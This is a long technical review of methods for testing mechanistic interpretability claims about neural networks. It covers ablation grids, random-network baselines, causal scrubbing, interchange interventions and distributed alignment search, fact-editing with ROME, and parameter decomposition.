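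*The Neuroscience Lens*, an online guide to testing claims in interpretability, recommends extending this to a grid with a row for each circuit and a column for each task. Each cell records how much ablating the circuit harms the task. If the circuits are specific, the large numbers lie on the diagonal, which is usually the only part researchers report. A row of large numbers points to a bottleneck, a circuit that many tasks depend on but that may not carry out any of them. The guide compares a bottleneck to a factory's power line, which is not part of any particular manufacturing process even though cutting it stops production.

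Han and colleagues did almost the reverse, measuring everything except the diagonal. They also give an example of a double dissociation in ordinary writing, in which they asked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. With the top 5% of language neurons set to zero, the model got the physics right but made grammatical mistakes. With the top 5% of physical-reasoning neurons set to zero, it wrote grammatically but got the physics wrong. This is a single chosen example, and the averages over thousands of task pairs are better evidence.

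However, double dissociations can appear without separate mechanisms. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a network that produced apparent double dissociations with a single mechanism. Damage to such a network has slightly different effects each time, and the differences between its scores on two tasks form a bell curve. The first task suffers much more at one end of the curve and the second at the other, so picking a case from each end gives a double dissociation. This is a serious problem for studies of a few unusual patients, but less serious for an experimenter who can ablate at will, choose which parts to ablate using one set of prompts and test them on another, and report every cell of the grid.

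In Jonas and Kording's simulated processor, removing the "Donkey Kong transistors" stopped only *Donkey Kong*, and removing certain others stopped only *Space Invaders*. This double dissociation is perfect, and it is completely reproducible because the processor is deterministic. Yet no transistor is specialised for either game, and better statistics cannot fix the error of inferring that one is. Jonas and Kording point out that the finding would be unlikely to generalise to other games.

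Games are a poor choice of behaviour for this experiment because each game uses many functions at once, so comparing two games does not isolate any of them. Jonas and Kording suggest that removing transistors would be more informative if the processor could be made to repeat one mathematical operation at every step, because damage would then show which circuit performs the operation.

The same caution applies to language models. Han and colleagues partly address it by requiring neurons chosen for one task to affect other tasks in the same domain, much like requiring a *Donkey Kong* transistor to matter for other games of the same type. But their tasks may share something simpler than a kind of reasoning. They estimated importance at the last token before the answer, and most of the formal tasks have numbers as answers, so a neuron that helps to write numbers of any kind could look like a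 neuron for formal reasoning. Their checks for similarity between tasks compared the wording of the prompts, not the answers. Adding tasks that require a number but no calculation, such as copying one from earlier in the text, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what the people were feeling. Standard software reported task-related activity in its brain. The researchers had tested a very large number of locations without correcting for those that would pass by chance.

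*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem in a worse form. It reviews studies in which standard methods produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. Maps of the pixels that influenced an image classifier's output still looked sensible after its weights were randomised. Sparse autoencoders found features that seemed meaningful in untrained transformers, and searches of small random networks found several incompatible circuits for the same behaviour.

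Their proposed test is to apply the same method to randomised copies of the network. Let $T_{obs}$ be the score of the explanation for the trained network, such as a circuit's faithfulness, and let $T^{(b)}$ be the score for random copy $b$ of $B$. The p-value is then

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies with } T^{(b)} \geq T_{obs}}{B + 1}$$

This is the formula that Huang used, but with random networks in place of random heads.

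Méloux and colleagues tried it on probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's activations. They used 20 randomised networks in each experiment.

- **Sentiment.** Probes on every layer of the language model BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing. None did significantly better than probes on random networks.
- **Parts of speech.** Only the middle layers of BERT were significantly better than random networks.
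- **Geography.** Probes on Pythia-160M predicted the coordinates of places from their names. The last layers did significantly better than the same model with its original word embeddings but random layers after them.

A random network can do well because it transforms its input without destroying all the information in it. The activations still depend on whether a review contains the word "terrible", and a probe can learn to detect that. The negative result on sentiment is limited evidence, though. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a trained network passes the usual threshold of 0.05 only if it beats all 20. Using more random networks would make the test fairer.

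For ablation, comparison with a fully random network is a weak check. Such a network cannot do the IOI task, so there is hardly any performance for an ablation to remove. Méloux and colleagues call passing the test a very low bar and want comparisons with more meaningful alternatives. Han and colleagues made one by applying their method to GPT-2 small, which has learned language but fails at nearly all their reasoning tasks. If the four domains had appeared there too, they would probably have reflected the prompts and not the reasoning. The method separated language from the rest, but there was little sign of separate kinds of reasoning.

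Méloux and colleagues trace false explanations to a deeper cause, which is that the evidence often fits several explanations equally well. The effect of ablating a component has a definite value. The claim that the component is *where* the mechanism is located may not have a definite answer, because other components might be able to produce the same behaviour. They propose treating an explanation $e$ as a simplified model of the network, and scoring it by its average error on a stated set of questions:

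$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q)\big]$$

Each $q$ is a question about the network, such as how its output changes after a particular ablation, and $D$ measures the error. If exactly one explanation has the lowest average error, the questions are enough to identify it.

An OR circuit, in which either A or B alone is enough, shows why the choice of tests matters. If researchers test only whether the network still gives the right answer when everything outside the proposed circuit is removed, "A does it" and "B does it" both get perfect scores. Removing only A rules out "A does it", because the network still gives the right answer, and removing only B rules out "B does it" for the same reason. Removing both confirms that at least one is needed. Only "A or B" correctly predicts all of these results. Each added test needs its own ablation,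 so researchers have to choose which tests are worth running.

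## Testing a whole hypothesis about a mechanism

One way to choose the tests is to write down a complete hypothesis first and derive the tests from it. Experimenters who use ablation usually work in the opposite order. They remove a part, see which ability suffers, and name the part after that ability. A complete hypothesis states each step of the computation and where in the network it happens. Experimenters can use it to predict, before running any test, which changes to the network's internal state should leave the answer the same, which should change it, and what the new answer should be.

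### Causal scrubbing

Lawrence Chan and colleagues set out one such method in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. A hypothesis consists of a diagram of the network's computation, a simpler diagram of the proposed explanation, and a list of which nodes correspond. If the hypothesis is right, network nodes with no counterpart in the explanation should not matter. When two inputs give a node in the explanation the same value, the matching activations in the network should also be interchangeable. The experimenter swaps them and checks whether the behaviour persists.

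Suppose a network takes three numbers, and a researcher thinks it answers "yes" if the first or the second is greater than 3. On this hypothesis, component A checks the first number, component B checks the second, and component D combines the results. Component C also feeds into D but contributes nothing useful, and the third number is irrelevant. One round of causal scrubbing then goes like this:

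1. Pick an input, such as (5, 6, 7). The right answer is "yes".
2. Draw another input with the same answer, such as (8, 0, 4). On this input, A should find a number greater than 3 and B should not.
3. For A, draw any input whose first number is greater than 3, such as (6, 9, 1). Compute A's activation from the 6, taking the other two numbers from a random input.
4. For B, draw any input whose second number is 3 or less, such as (7, 2, 5). Compute B's activation from the 2, again taking the other numbers from a random input.
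5. Compute C's activation on another random input.
6. Run D on these three activations, and compare the output with the right answer for (5, 6, 7).

The experimenter repeats this many times and averages the loss. If A also responds to the third number, or if C matters after all, some of the swaps will produce wrong answers. The score is

$$\text{performance recovered} = 100 \times \frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{normal}}}$$

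where $L_{\text{normal}}$ is the network's usual loss, $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ is its loss after the swaps, and $L_{\text{shuffled}}$ is its loss when the right answers are in random order.

Redwood Research chose resampling over zeros and means because experimenters usually want to claim that a component carries no information relevant to the task, rather than that the network would work with the component deleted. Replacing an activation with one from a random input keeps the component's usual spread of values and breaks only its connection with the current input.

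The team tried the method on a small transformer that checks whether a string of parentheses balances. They thought three attention heads supplied the answer. Two of them checked that the string had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and started with an opening one, and the third checked that no parenthesis closed before it opened. This hypothesis recovered 88% of performance when it also specified where the first two heads got their information, 84% when it specified this for the third head instead, and 72% when it specified this for all three. The score fell because a more specific hypothesis permits more swaps. A single run under the most specific version could combine activations from 51 inputs. The explanation was roughly right, but it missed or misdescribed something the network uses.

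Causal scrubbing also showed that the standard account of induction heads was incomplete. On that account, the heads continue a repeated sequence by finding an earlier copy of the current token and predicting whatever followed it. In a two-layer model, this hypothesis recovered only 35% of performance. The team raised the figure to 86% by revising the hypothesis so that the heads could match three tokens in a row instead of one and receive information along more routes. A hypothesis that permits no swaps would recover 100% without explaining anything, so the increase is impressive only to the extent that the revised hypothesis is still specific.

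Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's creators, later wrote that its main contribution was negative. It had given mediocre results on IOI, and Shlegeris believed that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of anything in a model larger than a toy. The team stopped doing interpretability research a few months after publishing. Another researcher replied that the method had worked fairly well on toy models, and that an existing explanation of how a small network does modular arithmetic had held up when tested with it. A strict test should give low scores to incomplete explanations, so low scores on larger models are no reason to reject the method.

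### Interchange interventions

Causal scrubbing checks that behaviour survives swaps that should make no difference. Experimenters can also make swaps that should change the answer, and check that it changes to the right one. This is the usual test in causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm is an accurate simplification of a complicated system. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, define the ideal case as

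$$\tau\big(\mathcal{L}_{I \leftarrow i}(x)\big) = \mathcal{H}_{\tau(I \leftarrow i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm, and $\tau$ translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables. $I \leftarrow i$ means setting part of the network to the value $i$. The equation requires that intervening on the network and then translating the result give the same answer as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm.

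Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks one part of it holds the sum of the first two. The researcher runs the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), and a source input, (4, 5, 9), then copies the part's activation from the source run into the base run. This is an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching in which the researcher uses the hypothesized algorithm to predict the exact result.

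| What the part holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| First number + second number | (4 + 5) + 3 = 12 |
| Second number + third number | 1 + (5 + 9) = 15 |
| First number only | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| Nothing that affects the answer | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |

Only an output of 12 supports the hypothesis. If the researcher had replaced the part's activation with zero or a mean, a wrong total would have shown that the part mattered but not which of the three quantities it held.

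A trained network seldom gives the predicted answer every time, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which is the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{number of swaps with matching outputs}}{\text{number of swaps tested}}$$

### Learning where a variable is

The researcher in the last example already had a part of the network in mind. In early work, researchers had to guess which alignments to test. According to Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, this was a clear limitation, because a wrong guess could miss a real structure. There may also be no separate group of neurons to find, if the network stores each variable in a combination of neurons that it also uses for other variables.

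Geiger and colleagues show this with a network that computes "$x_1$ and $x_2$" for inputs of 0 or 1. It has two hidden units, and answers "true" if their sum is greater than 1.8:

$$H_1 = x_1\cos 20^\circ - x_2 \sin 20^\circ, \qquad H_2 = x_1 \sin 20^\circ + x_2\cos 20^\circ$$

The proposed algorithm stores $x_1$ in one variable and $x_2$ in another, then combines them. Let the base input be (0, 1) and the source input (1, 1). Replacing the base's value of $x_1$ with the source's should make the algorithm compute "1 and 1", which is true.

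| State | $H_1$ | $H_2$ | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | False |
| Source (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | True |
| Base with $H_1$ from the source | 0.60 | 0.94 | 1.54 | False |
| Base rotated by −20°, first coordinate swapped, rotated back | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | True |

Swapping the neuron $H_1$ fails because each neuron mixes the two inputs. Rotating the hidden state by −20° undoes the mixing, so the first coordinate is exactly $x_1$, and swapping it gives the predicted answer.

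In a real network nobody knows the right rotation, so distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it. The experimenter chooses a layer and decides how many coordinates each variable gets. For a rotation $R$, the state after a swap is

$$h' = R^{-1}\big(P_0 R\,h_{\text{base}} + P_1 R\,h_{\text{source}}\big)$$

where $P_1$ keeps only the variable's coordinates and $P_0$ keeps only the others. The network runs on from $h'$, and the loss measures how far its output is from the algorithm's output after the same swap. Training adjusts $R$ to reduce this loss and leaves the network's own weights alone. A later version, described in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many coordinates each variable needs.

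Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on small networks that took two pairs of objects and answered true if both pairs matched or neither did. For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, and (A, B, C, C) is false. The natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the results. In the first layer, DAS found an alignment with this algorithm that had an IIA of 100%, while the best alignment from a search over groups of neurons reached 60%. For a rival algorithm that stores the identity of the first object, DAS never did much better than the 50% expected by chance, so the test can reject a hypothesis. However, these figures are the best of three runs and come from the data used for training.

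Another experiment shows that an explanation can get a perfect score and still misdescribe what the network stores. BERT judged whether one sentence entails another, as "a man is in a taxi" entails "a man is in a car". DAS found dimensions that behaved like a variable for whether the first word entails the second, with an IIA of 100%. But Geiger and colleagues could split these dimensions almost perfectly into two parts, each representing the identity of one word. So the dimensions stored the two words separately, rather than whether one entails the other. When the researchers ran the same check on the object-matching networks, they found no such split.

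### Several explanations for one network

More than one explanation may get a perfect score. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) measures how often this happens by checking every candidate explanation in networks small enough to allow it. One network computed XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. Even this function has several natural algorithms. A network could compute "A or B" and "A and B", and answer true if only the first holds. It could instead compute "A but not B" and "B but not A", and answer true if either holds.

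The search used two strategies. The first was to look for circuits that reproduce the behaviour, then work out what each part computes. This yielded 85 circuits that reproduced XOR perfectly, with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 combinations of circuit and interpretation. The second was to start from an algorithm and look for it in the activations, as with DAS. This yielded 159 mappings with perfect scores. Larger networks had more explanations.

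XOR has only four possible inputs, so it provides very little behaviour for telling explanations apart. A language task would provide far more, but larger networks also allow more candidate explanations, and there is no general guarantee that testing will leave only one. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that two models can have more than one alignment between them.

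How much this matters depends on the researcher's goal. Any explanation that lets a researcher reliably predict or control a network is enough for that purpose, but finding out which computation the network performs requires stricter criteria than those used in the search.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

The rotation in DAS is one kind of alignment map, a reversible function that re-expresses a network's state in new coordinates. Some networks may store variables in curved or otherwise non-linear ways that no rotation can isolate, so researchers have a reason to try more flexible maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that meets five conditions:

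- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No two inputs produce the same state in any layer.
- In every layer, there is a state that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The second condition means that different inputs produce different states, so a flexible enough map can compute the value of any variable in any algorithm from the state. The third means that for any answer the algorithm gives after a swap, some state makes the network give the same answer, and the map can send the swapped values to that state. The conditions are mild. Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost certainly holds for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce all their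 outputs.

They also trained such maps, using reversible neural networks. On IOI, they tested an algorithm that checks whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA and picks the answer accordingly. The maps reached an IIA of 100% on Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. Rotations came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained. On the object-matching task, the IIA with rotations fell sharply in the third layer, which suggested that the variables were no longer there in usable form, but with flexible maps it stayed near 100% in every layer.

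Geiger and colleagues had already found that even rotations could raise the IIA in a random network if its hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than its 16-number input.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but not the conclusion that causal abstraction is empty. They argue that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense if some map gives perfect control over the network in the algorithm's terms. But they think a good explanation should also help predict what the network will do on new inputs or after further training, which a map contrived to fit known cases is unlikely to do. They cite evidence that variables found with linear maps help predict whether a model will handle variants of a task, such as prices in a different currency.

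An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this reply. Their IOI maps worked on new prompts but failed when the prompts used names absent from training. A map that had found a real variable for the order of the names should work whichever names are used. New prompts with the same names would not have exposed this problem, so researchers who use causal abstraction need to test their maps on inputs that differ in kind from the training data.

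Restricting the map to linear functions is not enough either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tried to make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether Pythia-1B continued with a singular or plural verb. "The man next to the counter" would lead to "is" and "The woman next to the counter" to "are", a rule that English does not have. Rotations had some effect, and maps that could also stretch and skew two of the rotated dimensions had a much stronger one. These maps joined a direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects to an unrelated direction that controls the verb.

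The same thing happened with a hypothesis that someone might actually propose. To add 27 and 64, a model might store whether to carry a one. Copying this variable from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations could not find such a variable in Llama-3.1-8B, but the slightly more flexible maps could. When Sutter, Yao and colleagues then ablated the two dimensions that supposedly held it, the model's accuracy at addition was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the intact model and about the same after removing random dimensions. The model evidently did not need these two dimensions, although the team acknowledges that later components might have compensated for the loss. A simple ablation thus caught an error that the more elaborate method had made.

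### What happens to the conflicts between ablations

A full hypothesis resolves some conflicts between ablation results. For example, the hypothesis that either A or B is sufficient correctly predicts the results of both single and joint ablations. A hypothesis also has to state what a part computes. An experimenter can test "this transistor is part of an adder" by swapping a value between inputs, but "this transistor runs *Donkey Kong*" doesn't specify a value to swap.

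Causal scrubbing only partly resolves the conflict over replacement values. The hypothesis and the dataset together determine the replacements, so the experimenter no longer chooses between zero and the mean. But resampling preserves whatever is the same for every input, so a hypothesis that left out the position-carrying connection in Miller and colleagues' tiny transformer would still pass.

Later components can still distort the result. Redwood Research cites the negative name movers in the IOI circuit. If a hypothesis omits them, causal scrubbing replaces their outputs with irrelevant ones, and the model performs better than it should. That improvement can hide the damage from other omissions. A score can also rise because the swaps break a harmful correlation. Suppose two components each add an error that is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the two errors always have the same sign.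 Their combined error has a variance of 4. If the experimenter takes the two components' outputs from different inputs, the variance falls to 2, so ignoring the correlation improves the hypothesis's score. Swaps may also create unnatural states, and DAS can succeed through pathways that natural inputs never activate.

Another weakness of IIA is that it checks only the final output and leaves everything outside the proposed mechanism untested. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) compared more than thirty ways of scoring explanations on ten systems whose correct explanations are known, including a simulated gas and the MOS 6502 processor. They also built six pairs of explanations, each with one correct and one subtly incorrect. IIA distinguished the correct explanation from the incorrect one in two of the six pairs.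 A score that also checked intermediate variables, and could intervene on several at once, did so in four. It succeeded on all six only when they added random disturbances to the variables that the explanation had left out.

The most reliable score in this comparison still depends on ablation, because disturbing everything outside the explanation is a joint ablation, much like a test of circuit faithfulness. The score also takes the alignment map as given, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently contrived map could still pass. For most of the systems, about 30 interventions were enough to expose a wrong explanation. But if an explanation is wrong in only one case in a thousand, an experimenter needs thousands of interventions to be fairly sure of catching the error, whatever the size of the network.

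## Ablating weights instead of activations

Most of the experiments so far replace activations, which a network computes afresh for every input, and leave the weights it learned in training unchanged. Researchers often assume that these experiments also show which weights are responsible. On that assumption, if restoring a layer's activations lets a model recall a fact again, the model should be storing the fact in or near that layer. Editing the weights can test this assumption, and the results have not agreed well with those from activation experiments.

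### Locating facts and editing them

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used causal tracing, the noise-and-restore method, to locate facts. The results pointed to MLP blocks in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. The paper combined this finding with an editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing).

As *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) explains, ROME treats the second weight matrix of an MLP block, $W$, as a memory that turns keys into values. The key $k_*$ is the vector that enters $W$ at the subject's last token. To make a model place Paris in England, ROME searches for a value $v_*$ that produces the answer "England" when it replaces the matrix's normal output. It then adds a matrix $\Delta$ chosen so that

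$$(W + \Delta)\,k_* \approx v_*$$

$\Delta$ has rank one, which means that it is a column vector multiplied by a row vector. A matrix like this reads a single number from its input and writes that multiple of a single output vector. The simplest one that does the job is

$$\Delta = \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,k_*^\top}{k_*^\top k_*}$$

which has no effect on inputs at right angles to $k_*$. ROME's own formula also uses statistics about the keys of other subjects.

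Meng and colleagues tried ROME at different layers and tokens. Edits worked best at the subject's last token and generalised best in the middle layers, as the tracing had suggested. They took this as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

That comparison averaged over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether it held for individual ones. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly. ROME and a related method usually edit somewhere in layers 4 to 9, but tracing placed many of these facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. For each fact and layer, they calculated

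$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{intact}} - p_{\text{noised}}}, \qquad \text{rewrite score} = \frac{q_{\text{after}} - q_{\text{before}}}{1 - q_{\text{before}}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the true answer and $q$ the probability of the false answer that the edit is meant to insert. If the probability of "Seattle" drops from 0.92 to 0 with noise and restoring a layer brings it back to 0.46, the tracing effect is 0.5.

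At layer 6, which ROME usually edits in GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13, so edits there worked slightly less well for facts that tracing located in that layer. In most layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

Some of this is probably a ceiling effect. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to predict, and the 94.7% may mostly reflect edits failing in the last layer. But the result also held for other measures of success, for GPT-2 XL, for a second set of facts, and for editing by ordinary fine-tuning. Across all combinations of method and task, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more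 than 3.2 percentage points.

Hase and colleagues also considered whether inserting a false fact was too different from tracing. They tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and replacing the answer with the model's output when noise is added to the subject. In a variant called fact forcing, they edited the weights so that the model would output the true answer despite the noise, which is nearly the same task as tracing. Fact forcing produced the strongest relationship, but tracing still explained only about an additional 3% of the variance.

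One explanation they offer is that many layers could store a given fact, and only some of them happen to. An edit to one layer could then override what the others contribute. But they note that swapping a transformer's layers around badly damages the model, which suggests that it matters where information enters the residual stream.

Their other explanation is that tracing measures where the model carries information while processing a prompt, whereas editing measures where a change to the weights best alters the answer. This seems right, and it means tracing could be accurate about what it measures. Tracing may also be inaccurate, since Li and Janson got different results when they replaced the noise with an optimised constant. But Hase and colleagues found the same lack of relationship when they located facts by zeroing activations, so the noise cannot fully explain it.

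A successful edit to one layer is weak evidence that the layer stores a fact if the same edit would have worked in most other layers. Many earlier studies used edits to confirm their findings without checking other layers. The evidence against this practice comes from short factual prompts and two fairly small models, so it may not apply to other kinds of knowledge.

### When patching and weight ablation agree

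Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, compares patching a component with deleting its contribution by editing the weights. In the simplest version of the theory, a network's decision depends on whether a sum is positive, and component $i$ adds $\beta_i\alpha_i(x)$ to the sum on input $x$. Patching the component from input $A$ into input $B$ changes the sum by

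$$\beta_i\big(\alpha_i(A) - \alpha_i(B)\big)$$

whereas ablating it on input $B$ changes the sum by

$$-\beta_i\,\alpha_i(B)$$

Patching therefore measures how much the component's contribution differs between the inputs, and ablation measures how large the contribution is on one of them. Either can be large while the other is small. Khemais gives a construction in which this reverses the conclusion. With two components, it works as follows:

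| State | Component 1 | Component 2 | Sum | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Input B | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | No |
| Input B, component 1 patched from A | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Input B, component 1 ablated | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | No |

The components are identical, so patching either one changes the decision, but ablating either one does not. Nothing in this network compensates for the ablation. Finding that a component matters under patching but not under ablation therefore does not prove self-repair, even though self-repair can produce the same results.

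Khemais studied a small transformer trained to look up values in a list. Patching the first layer's MLP block changed the answer 85% of the time, but removing the corresponding directions from its weights left 57% of the answers correct.

It would be easy to conclude that weights and activations give different answers, but Khemais also proves that for a single component they do not. Let $c$ be the activation that enters the component's output matrix $W$, and let $P$ pick out the directions to remove. Then

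$$\big(W(I - P)\big)\,c = W\big((I - P)\,c\big)$$

The left side edits the weights and the right side edits the activation. The network computes $c$ before $W$ acts on it, so editing $W$ cannot change $c$, and all later components receive the same input under both edits. In five trained transformers, the results of the two edits differed by less than 0.00001 logits, which is rounding error. Ablating a component's weights is a kind of zero ablation, and its results differ from those of patching because patching uses a different replacement value. In the simple additive theory, weight ablation and patching give the same result if the component contributes nothing on input A.

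The equivalence holds only if the network recomputes everything after the change. A calculation that holds an MLP block at its original output will be wrong if an ablated head feeds into that block. Khemais measured the size of this error for 39 combinations of ablated components. The larger the error, the less often the additive theory predicted the network's answer (rank correlation −0.83). A cut-off that separated good predictions from bad ones in the first 14 combinations failed to do so across all 39.

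Even if ablating weights is equivalent to ablating activations, one reason to work with weights is that researchers can divide them into units other than heads and neurons.

### Splitting weights into simple parts

Parameter decomposition, which some researchers think may begin a new wave of interpretability research, writes a network's weights as a sum of simple parts and tries to make each input depend on only a few of them. The most developed version comes from Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, several of whom work at the interpretability company Goodfire. They write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices:

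$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

Like ROME's edit, each part computes one number from the input, $V_c^\top x$, and outputs the vector $U_c$ multiplied by that number. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns.

Any matrix can be split like this, usually in infinitely many ways. For example, the 2 × 2 identity matrix, which outputs its input unchanged, is the sum of a part that copies the first number and a part that copies the second. It is also the sum of a part that copies the component along (1, 1) and a part that copies the component along (1, −1). If the network only ever receives multiples of (1, 1) or of (1, −1), the second split better describes how it uses the matrix, even though both add up to the same weights. An input of (3, 3), for instance, needs both parts of the first split but only one part of the second.

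To find a good split in a real network, Bushnaq and colleagues train the parts together with a second network. For every input and token position, the second network predicts each part's causal importance, $g_c$. A value of 1 means that the model needs the part there, and a value of 0 means that an experimenter should be able to remove it without changing the output. The training has four aims:

1. The parts should sum to the original weights. A leftover term makes up any difference, and training keeps it small and treats it as never needed.
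2. The model should need few parts on any one input, so there is a penalty on the total causal importance.
3. Every set of parts that includes the needed ones should be enough to produce the model's normal output.
4. Each part should be simple. Rank one is a limit on complexity, but a single rank-one part can still combine two unrelated computations. An extra penalty therefore makes a part that the model needs on half of all inputs cost slightly more than two parts that it needs on a quarter each.

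The third aim is where ablation comes in. During training, the method multiplies each part by a number

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c, \qquad 0 \leq r_c \leq 1$$

and runs the model with the weights $\sum_c m_c U_c V_c^\top$. A part with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength. A part with an importance of 0 can have any strength from nothing to full, depending on $r_c$. The output should stay close to the original whatever the values of $r_c$, and training penalises the KL divergence between the two.

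### Three versions of the method

The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, introduced the idea of splitting a network's weights into a sum of parts, only a few of which the network uses on any one input. Each part was as large as the whole network, so storing a hundred of them would take a hundred times the memory. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) replaced these with rank-one parts, added the network that predicts causal importance, and drew the values of $r_c$ at random. Researchers tested SPD mostly on toy models, though one study applied it to a single layer of GPT-2 small.

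Random values were too weak a test for language models. Most random choices do little harm, so the average error can be small even when a particular choice ruins the output. Bushnaq and colleagues found that after training with random values alone, a search could find ways of removing supposedly unneeded parts that made the model predict worse than random. Their version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), adds such a search to training. At each step, gradient ascent adjusts $r_c$ to do as much damage as possible, and the decomposition is then trained to withstand that damage.

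An unrestricted search would be too strict, because it could make unused parts look important. Suppose that 100 parts, all unused in any ordinary sense, each add a stray +0.1 or −0.1 to a logit, with equal numbers of each. The total is zero, but removing only the negative ones adds 5 to the logit. For evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the search use the same values of $r_c$ for a whole batch of texts, which makes the noise on any single text harder to exploit.

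### Why removing everything together is not enough

A circuit faithfulness test usually ablates everything outside the circuit at once. VPD requires the output to stay about the same when any combination of unneeded parts is fully or partly removed. The difference matters when errors cancel. Suppose part A adds 3 to the logit of the right answer, part B subtracts 3, and the rest of the model contributes 5. Removing both A and B leaves the logit at 5, but removing only A lowers it to 2.

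| Parts present | Logit | Change |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5 + 3 − 3 = 5 | — |
| Neither | 5 | 0 |
| Only A | 5 + 3 = 8 | +3 |
| Only B | 5 − 3 = 2 | −3 |

If an experimenter always removes A and B together, both look unneeded. But under VPD's rule both count as needed, because the change is $3(m_A - m_B)$, which is zero only when the two parts have the same strength.

The weaker rule would also allow explanations that have nothing to do with the network. Bushnaq and colleagues describe one that amounts to a lookup table. It has a separate invented part for every training text, with weights chosen to reproduce the model's output on that text, and each part is marked as needed only there. One more part, never marked as needed, makes everything sum to the original weights. If all the unneeded parts are removed together, the output matches the model's on every training text, but if some of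 the other invented parts stay in, they interfere with the output.

The stricter rule also lets researchers combine explanations. If the model needs the parts in set $S_1$ on one text and those in $S_2$ on another, a model with both sets should work on both texts.

Removing all the parts outside a circuit at once (joint removal) can be misleading. In one real example, a model had to close the angle bracket in "< u , v", and gave the right symbol a probability of 0.547. Ablating a group of attention parts in the second layer lowered this to 0.015, so the model clearly relies on them. Bushnaq and colleagues then ablated the same parts within the circuit they had found for this prediction. The probability fell to 0.021 when they also removed a damaging combination of outside parts (adversarial removal), but stayed at about 1.000 under joint removal, as if the attention parts did nothing. When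 they used joint removal to search for a circuit, they found one with only 14 parts that predicted the bracket correctly but failed completely under adversarial removal.

However, the rule does not settle every conflict. In an OR circuit, marking either A or B as needed satisfies the rule, and the penalty on importance discourages marking both. A decomposition could therefore mark the primary component and leave out the backup, or mark the backup and leave out the primary component.

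### Decomposing a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters and applied VPD to it. They split 24 of its weight matrices into parts, leaving out those that convert tokens to vectors and back. The decomposition had room for 38,912 parts but used only about 10,000, and the model needed an average of 205 of these at each token position.

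The table shows how well the model predicts text with different parts present. A lower loss is better, and the last column gives how much of its training the original model needed to reach the same loss.

| Parts present | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without the leftover term | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded parts at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
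| Only parts with an importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

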